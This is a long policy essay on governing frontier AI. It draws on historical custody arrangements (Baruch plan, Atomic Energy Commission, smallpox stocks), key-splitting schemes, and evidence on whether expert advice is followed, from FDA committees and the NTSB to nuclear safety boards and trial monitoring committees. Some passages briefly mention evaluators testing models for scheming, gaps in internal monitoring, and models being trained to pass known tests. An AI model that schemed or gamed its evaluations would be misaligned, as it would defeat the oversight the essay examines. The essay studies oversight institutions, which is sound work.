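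Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), mining interests lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and he replaced it with a vaguer "dominion" for ore still in the ground. He also added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

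The Soviet Union replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order, banning atomic weapons first, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months, and setting up a system of control afterwards. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto and later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because the Authority would interfere in a state's internal affairs. The UN's atomic commission still approved the main American ideas at the end of 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The General Assembly backed them in 1948 by 40 votes to 6. But neither vote could force the Soviet Union to give up its mines. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

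Wu finds mistakes by both the scientists and the diplomats. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from five to 25 years, so officials thought they could insist on their own terms. The plan offered the Soviet Union relief from a surprise atomic attack, but only if it stopped trying to catch up with a country that already knew how to make the weapon. Some technical assumptions were also wrong. By 1972 nobody had shown in practice that denaturing worked, and prospectors had found uranium in places where the consultants had not expected it.

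A company or country that was behind in AI would probably raise the same objection to a custodian, because even after it had handed over its models, the leader's researchers would still know everything they had learned.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's bombs

The United States did try civilian custody at home. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed the country's nuclear weapons under a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had five civilian commissioners, with Lilienthal as chairman. Scientists made many of the arguments for leaving the weapons with the AEC, though it was never a purely scientific custodian.

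The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes the argument that followed. General Kenneth Nichols, speaking for the armed forces, wanted a single chain of command over soldiers and their weapons. He also thought that soldiers could not rely on a bomb in battle unless they had already handled, assembled and repaired it. Norris Bradbury, who directed Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that skilled civilians who inspected them would also find ways to improve them. In February 1948, the AEC's scientific advisers agreed that there were valid technical reasons to delay the transfer. According to *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012), Lilienthal had another motive. His journals show that he thought the military was far too eager to use the weapon.

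Truman sided with the AEC on 24 July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. But the commission's custody was already more limited than it appeared, because it had too few staff to inspect and maintain the weapons without military help. By 1950, at a storage site called Baker, 11 AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who did this work under AEC supervision.

Presidents then gave the weapons to the military a few at a time. In 1950 Truman moved bomb assemblies without their nuclear cores to bases overseas. On 6 April 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred a small number of cores for use on Guam, and he told the AEC's chairman only after he had decided. President Eisenhower transferred more in 1953. In 1955 he left weapons above 600 kilotons in the AEC's custody even on military bases and ships, so the commission had to post civilian custodians there. This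 was impractical at sea, and in 1956 the AEC began appointing ship and base commanders as its custodians.

In 1959 Eisenhower gave the military custody of every weapon it had dispersed. According to a paper that reached the White House in 1961 with *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, the AEC still held less than 10% of the stockpile. It handed over the last finished weapons in 1967. By then the AEC itself saw no practical purpose in keeping them and calculated that giving them up would save $293,000 a year.

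The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president order the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so the commission could not have refused to hand them over. Civilian custody also became harder to fit into military plans once missiles had cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes. Early bombs had removable cores, which a civilian could keep in a separate building, but later designs were sealed. Wellerstein points out that the designers could have kept the cores separable if civilian custody had been the priority.

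He doesn't think the AEC was a very good guardian. It made every weapon in a stockpile that grew from about 1,000 in 1953 to about 18,000 in 1961. But he suspects that treating the bomb as something special in the early years helped prevent a more cavalier use of it.

An institute that held the key to an AI model would need better legal protection than the Atomic Energy Commission had, such as a rule that only a court or a legislature could take the key away. It would also need a say in how companies design their systems. Custody depends on being able to separate the key from the model's daily use, and a company could make that difficult without openly opposing custody.

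### The last smallpox virus

Two government laboratories hold the last declared stocks of the smallpox virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR in Koltsovo, Russia. Before vaccination eradicated it, smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*).

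The laboratories hold the virus but cannot use it as they like. *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), describes a scientific committee, convened in 1999, that oversees all research with the live virus, inspections of both sites and distribution of the virus's DNA to other researchers. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member governments vote, decides whether to destroy the stocks.

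Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that WHO originally planned to destroy the smallpox virus stocks in 1993 but put this off under pressure from the United States and other developed countries. In 1996 the World Health Assembly chose June 1999 instead, but the laboratories kept the virus past that date too, under what WHO still calls "temporary retention". WHO's advisory committee has since advised by consensus that they should keep it for research that would help against smallpox and mpox, a related disease. The Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans to review it by 2029.

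The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?* quotes the medical doctor Gareth Williams, who argued that the stocks had added little to scientific understanding in 30 years. He wrote that published genomes had made the intact virus "pretty redundant" as a research tool. The committee may have good reasons to disagree, but scientists who oversee research on a virus are perhaps less likely than others to conclude that the research is finished.

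No known outbreak has come from either store since eradication. WHO is supposed to inspect each site every two years, but its *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no inspection of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, probably because of the pandemic. The latest inspections were at VECTOR in November 2025 and at the CDC in spring 2026.

Custody also covers only known stocks, and Asher describes six forgotten samples that turned up in an American laboratory. Someone might even be able to make the virus from its published genome. For that reason, Inger Damon of the CDC and her co-authors, quoted in The Scientist, called the feasibility of destroying it for good "problematic".

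### Weinberg's permanent guardians

In *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy* (1972), Alvin Weinberg argued that nuclear technology needs permanent guardians. He described a "Faustian bargain" between nuclear engineers and society. The engineers offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy, and in return society had to maintain institutions more vigilant and longer-lived than it was used to. Plutonium loses half its radioactivity in about 24,000 years, so reactor waste will outlast any company that produces it. Weinberg compared the people who would look after it with the military "priesthood" that already guarded nuclear weapons against accidental use.

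He thought the bargain was worth making, but he also looked for ways to demand less of the guardians, such as burying the waste in salt, where it would need much less watching than in surface vaults.

A company can delete a model's weights, which nobody can do with plutonium, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists. Old models also become less dangerous as defences improve, so a guardian might have to watch each one for only a few years. But newer models would always need watching, so Weinberg's case for a permanent institution still applies.

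### Who would hold an AI model

Few writers on AI governance propose making scientists the custodians. Most proposals put governments in charge of the institution that holds the model, with scientists employed to run it.

The most developed version of scientific custody is a joint international laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues in July 2023, compared four possible institutions. Its 11 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who was then at OpenAI. One of the four institutions, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would acquire or develop advanced models and share access to them among member countries. Ho and colleagues likened it to the Atomic Development Authority and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. They thought it unclear whether the Collaborative could build models powerful enough to be useful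 without spreading dangerous technology.

Another of the four, an AI Safety Project, resembles CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would bring leading researchers together and give them extensive computing power. Its scientists would study leading developers' models by agreement but would not possess them. Ho and colleagues worried that the project might struggle to get enough access, and might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they were most useful.

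Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further that year in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Their proposal comes closest to the 1946 plan, including its "red light", because any advanced training run elsewhere would be a violation. Like the proposals by Ho and colleagues, it is an outline, and the hardest part would be persuading the leading countries to join.

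In a more modest version, a third party holds the weights. Software companies already use escrow agents, who keep a supplier's source code and release it to a customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI custodian would have to go further, holding the only usable copy of the weights and letting the company run the model in a computing centre that the custodian controlled. Few people, if any, seem to have worked this out in detail for a frontier model.

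The last version divides a key among several holders. Andrew Trask, founder of the privacy software project OpenMined, suggested part of this in *Building Safe A.I.* (2017). He showed how to encrypt a small neural network so that a person with the secret key could choose whether to unlock the network itself or only its individual predictions. Computing with encrypted weights has been much too slow for frontier models, so a practical system would probably decrypt them inside a secure enclave.

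The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a key among several people. If any three of five holders should be able to recover the key together, the designer picks a random parabola whose height at zero is the key and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can recover the key. Two holders learn nothing about it, because their points are compatible with every possible key.

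Outside experts already do something like this for the internet. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, protects them from forgery with a master key that it stores at two sites. Volunteers from the technical community who do not work for ICANN help control access to the key. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must normally be present before anyone can use the key there.

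### Testing the case

The most basic objection to custody is that model weights are easy to copy. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice that some is missing, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A custodian who receives a model after training can never be sure it is the only copy. Custody would therefore have to begin before training, perhaps in the custodian's own computing centre, with every checkpoint encrypted when saved.

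A rival could still train a similar model, and the 1946 approach would be to ban all large training runs outside the authorized laboratory. Frontier training needs so much computing power that a ban might be enforceable for a while. But Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that cost $1 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in four years, and many more people could train one unnoticed. Custody might then give the world a few years to prepare for each generation of models, which could be very valuable but would be much less than permanent control.

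The custodian would also be an obvious target for thieves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, includes model theft among seven security risks of giving outside evaluators access. It also recommends limiting how long access lasts, which a permanent custodian can't do. If the company also keeps a usable copy, thieves have two places to try. If it doesn't, preventing theft depends on the custodian's security, and a scientific institute may have less money for this than the company.

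Splitting the key among several holders helps with this. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any one holder's share, independently of the others. With five holders, any three of whom can rebuild the key, the chance of stealing enough shares is about 0.1%. If each holder also has an independent 5% chance of being unavailable when the company needs the key, the company is locked out about 0.1% of the time. Requiring all five shares would make theft almost impossible but would lock the company out 23% of the time. The calculation fails if all five holders use the same faulty software, because one attack could then expose every share. Splitting the key also doesn't protect against a thief who reaches the weights while the company's computers are using them.

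A custodian who runs the system may become its developer. The consultants of 1946 wanted this because they thought only people who did the work could recognize new dangers. But a laboratory that builds the most capable models to understand them has its own projects to protect and would need somebody else to check it. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

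The smallpox arrangement suggests a way to limit the problem, since different bodies keep the virus, oversee the research and decide on destruction. An institute could similarly hold a key without building models, and rely on embedded evaluators to tell it when to refuse. But it would then know only what the evaluators knew, the weakness the consultants were trying to avoid.

The speed of change is the remaining difficulty. If a model changes every week, a copy that a custodian received last month is already out of date. A custodian who had to approve every change would delay urgent repairs. ICANN's key ceremonies offer a partial answer. They usually take place every three months, and at each one the participants authorize the keys used for daily operations until the next. An AI custodian could similarly unlock training for a fixed period and require a new decision before the next one. The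 company could make any changes it wanted during each period, including bad ones, so the period would have to be short enough to limit the damage.

Even an outdated copy could be useful as evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research could have queried the model directly if a third party had held a copy and had the right to let investigators use it. Companies might accept such an archive more readily than a shared key, because they could keep training and running their models without the archivist's permission.

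## Whether advice without power is followed

A veto or a shared key is worth its drawbacks only if weaker arrangements fail. Decades of governments and drug companies accepting and rejecting scientific advice provide evidence on whether they do, but it is harder to interpret than the percentages make it seem.

### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee of scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose other members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, both Nobel laureates.

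The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse the programme. Designers could then make the bomb as powerful as they liked by adding deuterium, which was cheap, until it was too heavy to deliver. Six members wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building it. Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

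The US Atomic Energy Commissioners usually decided on new weapons themselves, after consulting the Defense Department. But in a report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they wrote that they could not finally settle the question of the hydrogen bomb within the commission. They split three to two against a crash programme and left the decision to President Truman. On 31 January 1950 he ordered the work to go ahead.

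The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. By then Oppenheimer had changed his position. Edward Teller's work in 1951 had shown that the bomb was feasible, and Oppenheimer thought the Soviets would inevitably build one. But in his 1975 Scientific American article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the weapons physicist Herbert York judged the committee's original advice basically correct.

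Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb may be the most famous case of a leader overruling his scientists, but it is weak evidence that leaders ignore science. He could have believed every technical statement in the committee's report and still made the same decision. The report estimated a better than even chance of success within five years, which would encourage someone who feared that a rival would get there first. Truman rejected the committee's moral and strategic judgement, on which physicists have no special authority. The committee seems to have recognised the difference between this judgement and its technical findings, because it attached its members' recommendations separately from its account of the weapon.

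The committee's report also stayed classified until the 1970s, although the committee had wanted the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. Voters did not know about the advice, so they could not ask Truman why he had rejected it, and no rule required him to explain himself to the committee.

### The approval of aducanumab

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug, normally in public, before deciding on it. The vote does not bind the agency.

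Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab clears deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain. In March 2019 Biogen stopped its two large trials early because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would fail. Six months later the company announced that the prediction had been wrong. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) reports that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial found no significant benefit.

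In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it was reasonable to treat the one positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes, according to East Idaho News' *In controversial decision, FDA approves first new Alzheimer’s disease drug*.

The following June, the FDA instead granted the drug "accelerated approval", which requires a company to show only that its drug changes something reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the amyloid deposits. According to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, the FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months. It switched after an internal council reacted badly to that idea, and reviewed the drug under the new standard in three weeks. The FDA did not ask the outside committee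 about accelerated approval. It had also written the committee's briefing document jointly with Biogen, although the agency's statisticians doubted the evidence.

The FDA changed the question after its advisers had answered and did not ask them again, which is not quite the same as overruling them. This can happen to any adviser who cannot choose the question. An AI company could ask outside scientists whether a model is safe to release, be told no, and then use it internally without consulting them about that use.

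Three committee members resigned, and one called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Several large hospital systems declined to offer the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had projected revenue of up to $18 billion a year, but the drug earned $3 million in 2021. The company discontinued it in January 2024 and denied that safety or effectiveness was the reason, according to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

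The FDA did not follow the committee's advice, but almost everyone else did. Hospitals and insurers had their own experts who could read the trial results, so the committee's advice cannot fully explain their refusal. But its public vote must have made refusal easier to defend. Medicare also had power because it covered most of the likely patients and could decline to pay. No buyer has that kind of power over an AI model that a company uses only for its own research.

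### How often the FDA departs from its committees

Aducanumab is an unusual case, because the FDA usually agrees with its advisory committees. The best study of these committees, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), covers all 409 meetings of the agency's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. It compares 298 votes with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The agency had acted in line with 262 of them, or 88%.

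For new drugs, the FDA departed from the committee's vote more often when the vote was negative. It approved 142 of the 147 drugs that committees had supported and 20 of the 60 that they had opposed. Half of those 20 approvals came more than 700 days after the vote, and in many of these cases there may have been new evidence, so they do not necessarily show that the FDA disregarded the advice. The FDA rarely reconvened the committee to consider new evidence.

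An earlier study seems to contradict this one. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including some on medical devices. It found that the FDA departed from its committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and that in three-quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than the committee.

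Most of this contradiction disappears once the two studies use the same time limit. The FDA tends to be slower than its committees to support a drug, but more permissive in the end, and Zhang and colleagues followed each vote for only a year. In the later study, a year after the votes on new drugs, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that committees had supported and had approved eight that they had opposed, so it was stricter than its advisers in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73%. By November 2022 it had approved most of the drugs it had held back and some more of those the committees had opposed, so it was more lenient in 20 of the 25 disagreements at that point.

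The time limit matters for AI because most proposals concern the first few weeks after a warning. A company that holds back a model for two months after a bad report and then releases it could count as having followed the advice or ignored it, depending on when somebody checks and whether the company fixed the problem.

The FDA's use of its committees has changed since these studies. The investment bank Jefferies counted only seven relevant meetings in 2025, and the agency went against the advice in three of them, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024 (BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). With so few meetings, three or more departures would happen by chance about 9% of the time even if the true rate were still 16%.

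The fall in the number of meetings is harder to attribute to chance. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that FDA advisory committees met 38 times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025. Agency officials also told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members, a job that career staff used to do. One senior official, speaking anonymously, complained to reporters that the committees were slow and costly and that their members did not prepare. An agency that can choose whether to consult its advisers can avoid unwelcome advice without having to overrule it.

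### Company ethics boards

AI companies also tried general advisory boards, with poor results. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council to discuss the ethics of its AI work. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council after nine days, before it had met.

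Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more serious advisory board. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice not to put facial recognition on the cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of Taser-armed drones. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project at about the same time.

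These nine people had no authority over the drones, but by resigning publicly they could embarrass a company that had used their names to reassure people. A board can do this only once, and the company then loses advisers who were willing to criticize it and may replace them with more agreeable ones.

Technical evaluators have largely replaced these ethics boards, and companies have also moved some of the authority to internal bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The evaluators know far more about the models than the boards did. METR's staff at Anthropic have accounts on the company's systems and publish detailed findings, whereas Google's council would have met four times a year for discussion. But the evaluators' contracts cover narrower questions, and a team that has agreed to test for scheming is poorly placed to object to a product like Axon's drones, where the technology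 may work as intended.

### Three ways to give advice weight

Other fields have kept advice separate from control without making advisers depend on goodwill. The table compares three arrangements. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Adviser | What the adviser sees | Who decides | Who must answer, and when | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Wreckage, flight recorders, records and witnesses | For aviation rules, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The Secretary of Transportation, within 90 days | 82% in 2008, by the board's own grading |
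| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) | Nuclear weapons facilities, their staff and information | The Secretary of Energy | The Secretary, within 45 days, with a plan for accepted advice within a further 90 | — |
| Data monitoring committee of a clinical trial | Interim results that show which patients got the drug | The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company | The sponsor, on terms in the committee's charter | — |

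#### Accident investigators

The NTSB investigates aviation accidents in the United States, while the FAA writes and enforces the safety rules. Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. An investigation may find that the regulator was partly to blame, and a regulator is unlikely to be the best judge of its own fault.

The NTSB has no power to make anyone adopt its recommendations. Its guide for recipients, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, begins its list of tips with "Please respond" and asks for an answer within 90 days, or 30 for urgent matters. Recipients may decline to act, but according to the FAA, they must formally reply with what they are doing or why they are doing nothing. The FAA keeps its own replies in a database, so anyone who investigates a later crash can look up what the agency was told and how it answered.

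NTSB recommendations have a high acceptance rate. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, with little change in between, probably because each figure covers all the recommendations made up to that year. The board itself decides whether a response is acceptable, using the categories in NTSB's *Status Explanation*. This is better than letting the FAA judge its own compliance, but the board also has some interest in a good record.

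Other counts are less favourable. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed 1,396 recommendations that the board had made to the FAA since 2000. In nearly a quarter of cases, the board had either closed the recommendation with the FAA's response rated unacceptable or replaced it with a new one after another crash. The board was also dissatisfied with the FAA's response to about a third of the 187 recommendations that were still open.

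Even an accepted recommendation may not have changed anything in practice. In the 1990s, Congress's auditors visited sites to check on seven of the board's recommendations (GAO, *Aviation Safety*). The tracking systems listed five of them as closed, but airports and others still had work to do on four of those five.

An agency that must answer advice by a deadline may still take years to act on it. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in July 1996 and killed 230 people, the NTSB recommended that December that the FAA make fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA issued its main rule on this in July 2008, almost 12 years later. The recommendation was still useful then because aircraft designs last for decades, but advice about a particular AI model might be useless after a year.

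#### The nuclear weapons facilities

The second board's position is closer to that of an outside scientist at an AI company. The US Energy Department runs the country's nuclear weapons facilities and also regulates their safety. DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016) therefore has the board advise the Secretary of Energy in the Secretary's role as both "operator and regulator". A frontier AI company that writes its own safety policy and decides whether it has complied is in much the same situation.

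The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) requires the board to send the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before it issues a recommendation. Once the recommendation is public, the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, according to the DNFSB. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board can reaffirm or revise its advice, and the Secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons and report to Congress. When the danger is severe or imminent, the recommendation goes to the president. The European Commission does not have to give its AI panel such an explanation when it closes an alert.

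In February 2020 the board advised against planned changes to the department's nuclear safety rules. The Secretary asked for 45 more days to reply, and the board agreed the next day (Leone, 2020, *DNFSB Gives Energy Dept. More Time to Reply to Recommendation*). In June the department accepted part of the advice. The board reaffirmed its advice in revised form a year later, and that October a new Secretary gave her final reasons in the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy’s Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021). The exchange took 20 months and produced a public record of each side's views and their remaining disagreements, which Truman's scientists never got.

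Other recommendations had mixed results. In 2014 the department accepted one on emergency preparedness but said it would need longer than the required year to carry it out (Jacobson and Fletcher, 2014, *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer*). In 2019 it rejected one meant to protect workers and the public from accidents at the Savannah River Site's tritium plants (Leone, 2019, *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*).

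In 2018 the department also issued an order restricting the board's access to facilities and staff. Congress responded the next year by changing the law to guarantee the board "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category the department had assigned to a facility. The board could not have won that dispute by itself. An evaluator whose access depends on a contract has no legislature to restore that access when the company narrows it.

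#### Data monitoring committees

In a blinded clinical trial, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor don't know who is getting the drug. This keeps hopes and commercial interests from influencing the results, but none of them would notice if the drug were killing people. The sponsor therefore appoints a small committee of outside doctors and statisticians. An independent statistician shows the committee the results by treatment group while the trial is still running. Using stopping rules set in advance, the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, usually without revealing the figures.

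The sponsor makes the decision, but it is in a weak position to argue with the committee. It has not seen the evidence, and looking at the evidence could ruin the trial. If the sponsor continued against the committee's advice and more patients died, its lawyers would find that decision very hard to defend.

In December 2006, the committee advising a Pfizer trial of about 15,000 people reported 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib, a heart drug, and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer ended the trial the same day, although it had spent around $800 million on the drug and had high hopes for it. The company followed advice in the kind of case where supporters of a veto expect advice to fail, when a lot of money is at stake.

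Sponsors seem to reject a recommendation to stop a trial very rarely, but these recommendations can be wrong. Biogen ended its aducanumab trials in 2019 after its independent committee's analysis found them unlikely to succeed. The analysis assumed that the drug would work equally well in both trials and that its effect would stay constant over time. Heidebrink and Paulson point out that nobody revisited these assumptions after changes to the trials had given patients different doses at different times. If Biogen had let the trials finish, the FDA's advisers might have had much clearer evidence in 2020. Biogen accepted its committee's analysis too readily, which helped create the dispute in which the FDA ignored its own advisers.

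AI evaluators could copy part of this design by keeping a set of tests that the company never sees, so that nobody could train a model to pass them, and reporting only whether the latest checkpoint had crossed a limit agreed beforehand. But the company would depend on them less than a sponsor depends on its committee, because it could run its own similar tests and persuade itself that the outsiders were wrong.

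### What goes with influence

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's advice when the committee was divided. It was also more likely to do so on questions about the safety of existing products than on new approvals. Neither advisers' conflicts of interest nor media coverage made a detectable difference. The finding on coverage casts some doubt on the idea that publicity would put pressure on AI companies. But nearly all FDA committees meet in public, so the study compared more coverage with less and can't show what would happen to advice that stayed secret.

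The cases suggest other conditions that help advice get followed. Pfizer's committee had evidence that nobody else had, and it answered a narrow question when the company needed the answer. The nuclear board can make the Secretary publish reasons, and Congress can step in if the reasons are poor. The hydrogen bomb committee unanimously opposed a crash programme, but it had none of these advantages, and the president feared a rival more than the weapon.

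How much the advice demands also matters, since companies readily take advice that is easy to follow and serves their interests. Outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026, and the company has since widened the monitoring's coverage. Advice to abandon a finished model would be a much harder test of whether a company listens to outsiders.

### Why high acceptance rates can mislead

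An acceptance rate measures how often the adviser and the decision-maker agreed, not how often the advice changed the decision. In the study by Daval and colleagues, the FDA eventually approved 78% of the new drugs, and its committees supported 71%. If the agency had ignored the votes and approved the same share of drugs at random, it would still have agreed with its committees about 62% of the time. It actually agreed with them 88% of the time. Even this difference may not be due to influence, because the FDA and its advisers read the same trial results and would often have reached the same conclusion separately.

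Capricor's heart-muscle treatment deramiocel is a good example. In June 2025 a senior FDA official cancelled the committee meeting on it, and the agency rejected it in July. A year later the FDA did convene a committee, which decided that Capricor had not proved the treatment's benefits (Fidler (2026), *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). In November the agency rejected the treatment again and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu (2026), *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). A table of votes and outcomes would count this as advice accepted, even though the FDA had reached the same decision once without the committee and stressed a different reason the second time.

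An agency can distort the acceptance rate even more by choosing when to ask for advice. Suppose it makes 100 decisions and would have agreed with its advisers on 80 of them anyway. On the other 20, it follows their advice five times and overrules them 15 times. Its acceptance rate is 85%, although the advice changed only five decisions. If the agency stops consulting them on ten of the 15 questions where it would have overruled them, the rate rises to 94%. The advisers have no more influence than before, and the public hears about fewer disagreements.

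The FDA may have maintained its record of following advice by choosing when to ask for it and whom to ask. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, while the agency agreed with its committees about as often as before. In 2025 it also began holding "expert panels" whose members it had picked itself. Critics quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, thought the panels were meant to look like real committees without the risk of recommendations that the agency "cannot predict". An AI company that chooses its evaluators and their questions could likewise produce a perfect record of following advice.

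Advisers also adjust their advice to what the recipient will accept. The law requires the nuclear safety board to consider whether its recommendations are technically and economically feasible, and the 30-day draft review lets the department object before anything is public. Both rules probably improve the advice, but they also raise the acceptance rate, because they give the board a reason to drop or soften recommendations that the Secretary would reject. Even without such rules, an evaluator who hopes for another contract may soften or drop recommendations that the client would reject.

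Some evidence does suggest that advice has real influence. Six drugs in the FDA study failed their first committee vote and passed a second, and the agency approved all six only after the second vote. Approval typically came 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. New trial results could explain much of the difference, but a public negative vote also seems to make officials wait for those results. Even a small part of that delay would matter for an AI model that its developer wants to release next week.

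These averages cannot settle the dispute over a veto, because they mostly reflect routine decisions and the veto's supporters are worried about rare ones. A company could accept 95 recommendations out of 100 and reject the five that would have cost it the most. A better test would record what the company planned to do before it received the advice and compare that with what it did. Embedded evaluators are well placed to collect this information because they can see release plans as well as test results, but their contracts would have to let them publish it.

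## Who pays and hires the scientists

An evaluator who depends on an AI company for fees or access has a reason to judge it leniently. She may also have friends who work there, or want a job there herself. Ties of money, career, friendship or belief that could bias a scientist's judgement are conflicts of interest. Most of them get worse as the evaluator gains power, because the company then has more to gain from influencing her.

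| Conflict | How it could bend her judgement | If she gains power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The company can replace her with someone more agreeable | Worse if the company still chooses and pays her |
| Equity | A bad report lowers the value of shares she owns | Worse, because her decisions move the price more |
| Future access | A harsh report could cost her a look at the next model | Worse under a contract, but much weaker if the law guarantees access |
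| Job offers | She may want to work for the company later | Worse, because her goodwill is worth more to it |
| Friendship | She has to judge people she likes | Somewhat worse, because a veto hurts them more than a critical paragraph |
| Shared belief | She interprets ambiguous results as her circle does | Worse, because others have less chance to correct her before the decision takes effect |
| Donors' stakes | The people who fund her work own part of the company or of a rival | Worse, because the donors have more riding on her findings |

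The effect of a scientist's power on what she loses by being honest is easiest to calculate when she owns shares in the company. Suppose she owns $200,000 of shares, and delaying a model would cut their price by a tenth. If she is an adviser whose warnings lead to a delay 5% of the time, an honest warning costs her $1,000 on average. If she has the same evidence but holds a veto, using it costs her $20,000.

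Conflicts of interest can also make a scientist too harsh. Someone with shares in a rival would profit from a delay, and someone whose whole circle expects AI to cause a catastrophe may read an ambiguous test result as a sign of one. The company can ignore such a scientist if she only advises, but it has to obey her if she holds a veto.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required its more polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. The auditor sent the readings to the state regulator, which could fine or close a plant that broke the limits. Because each plant chose and paid its own auditor, an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose clients.

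The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who came to them by random assignment.
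- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

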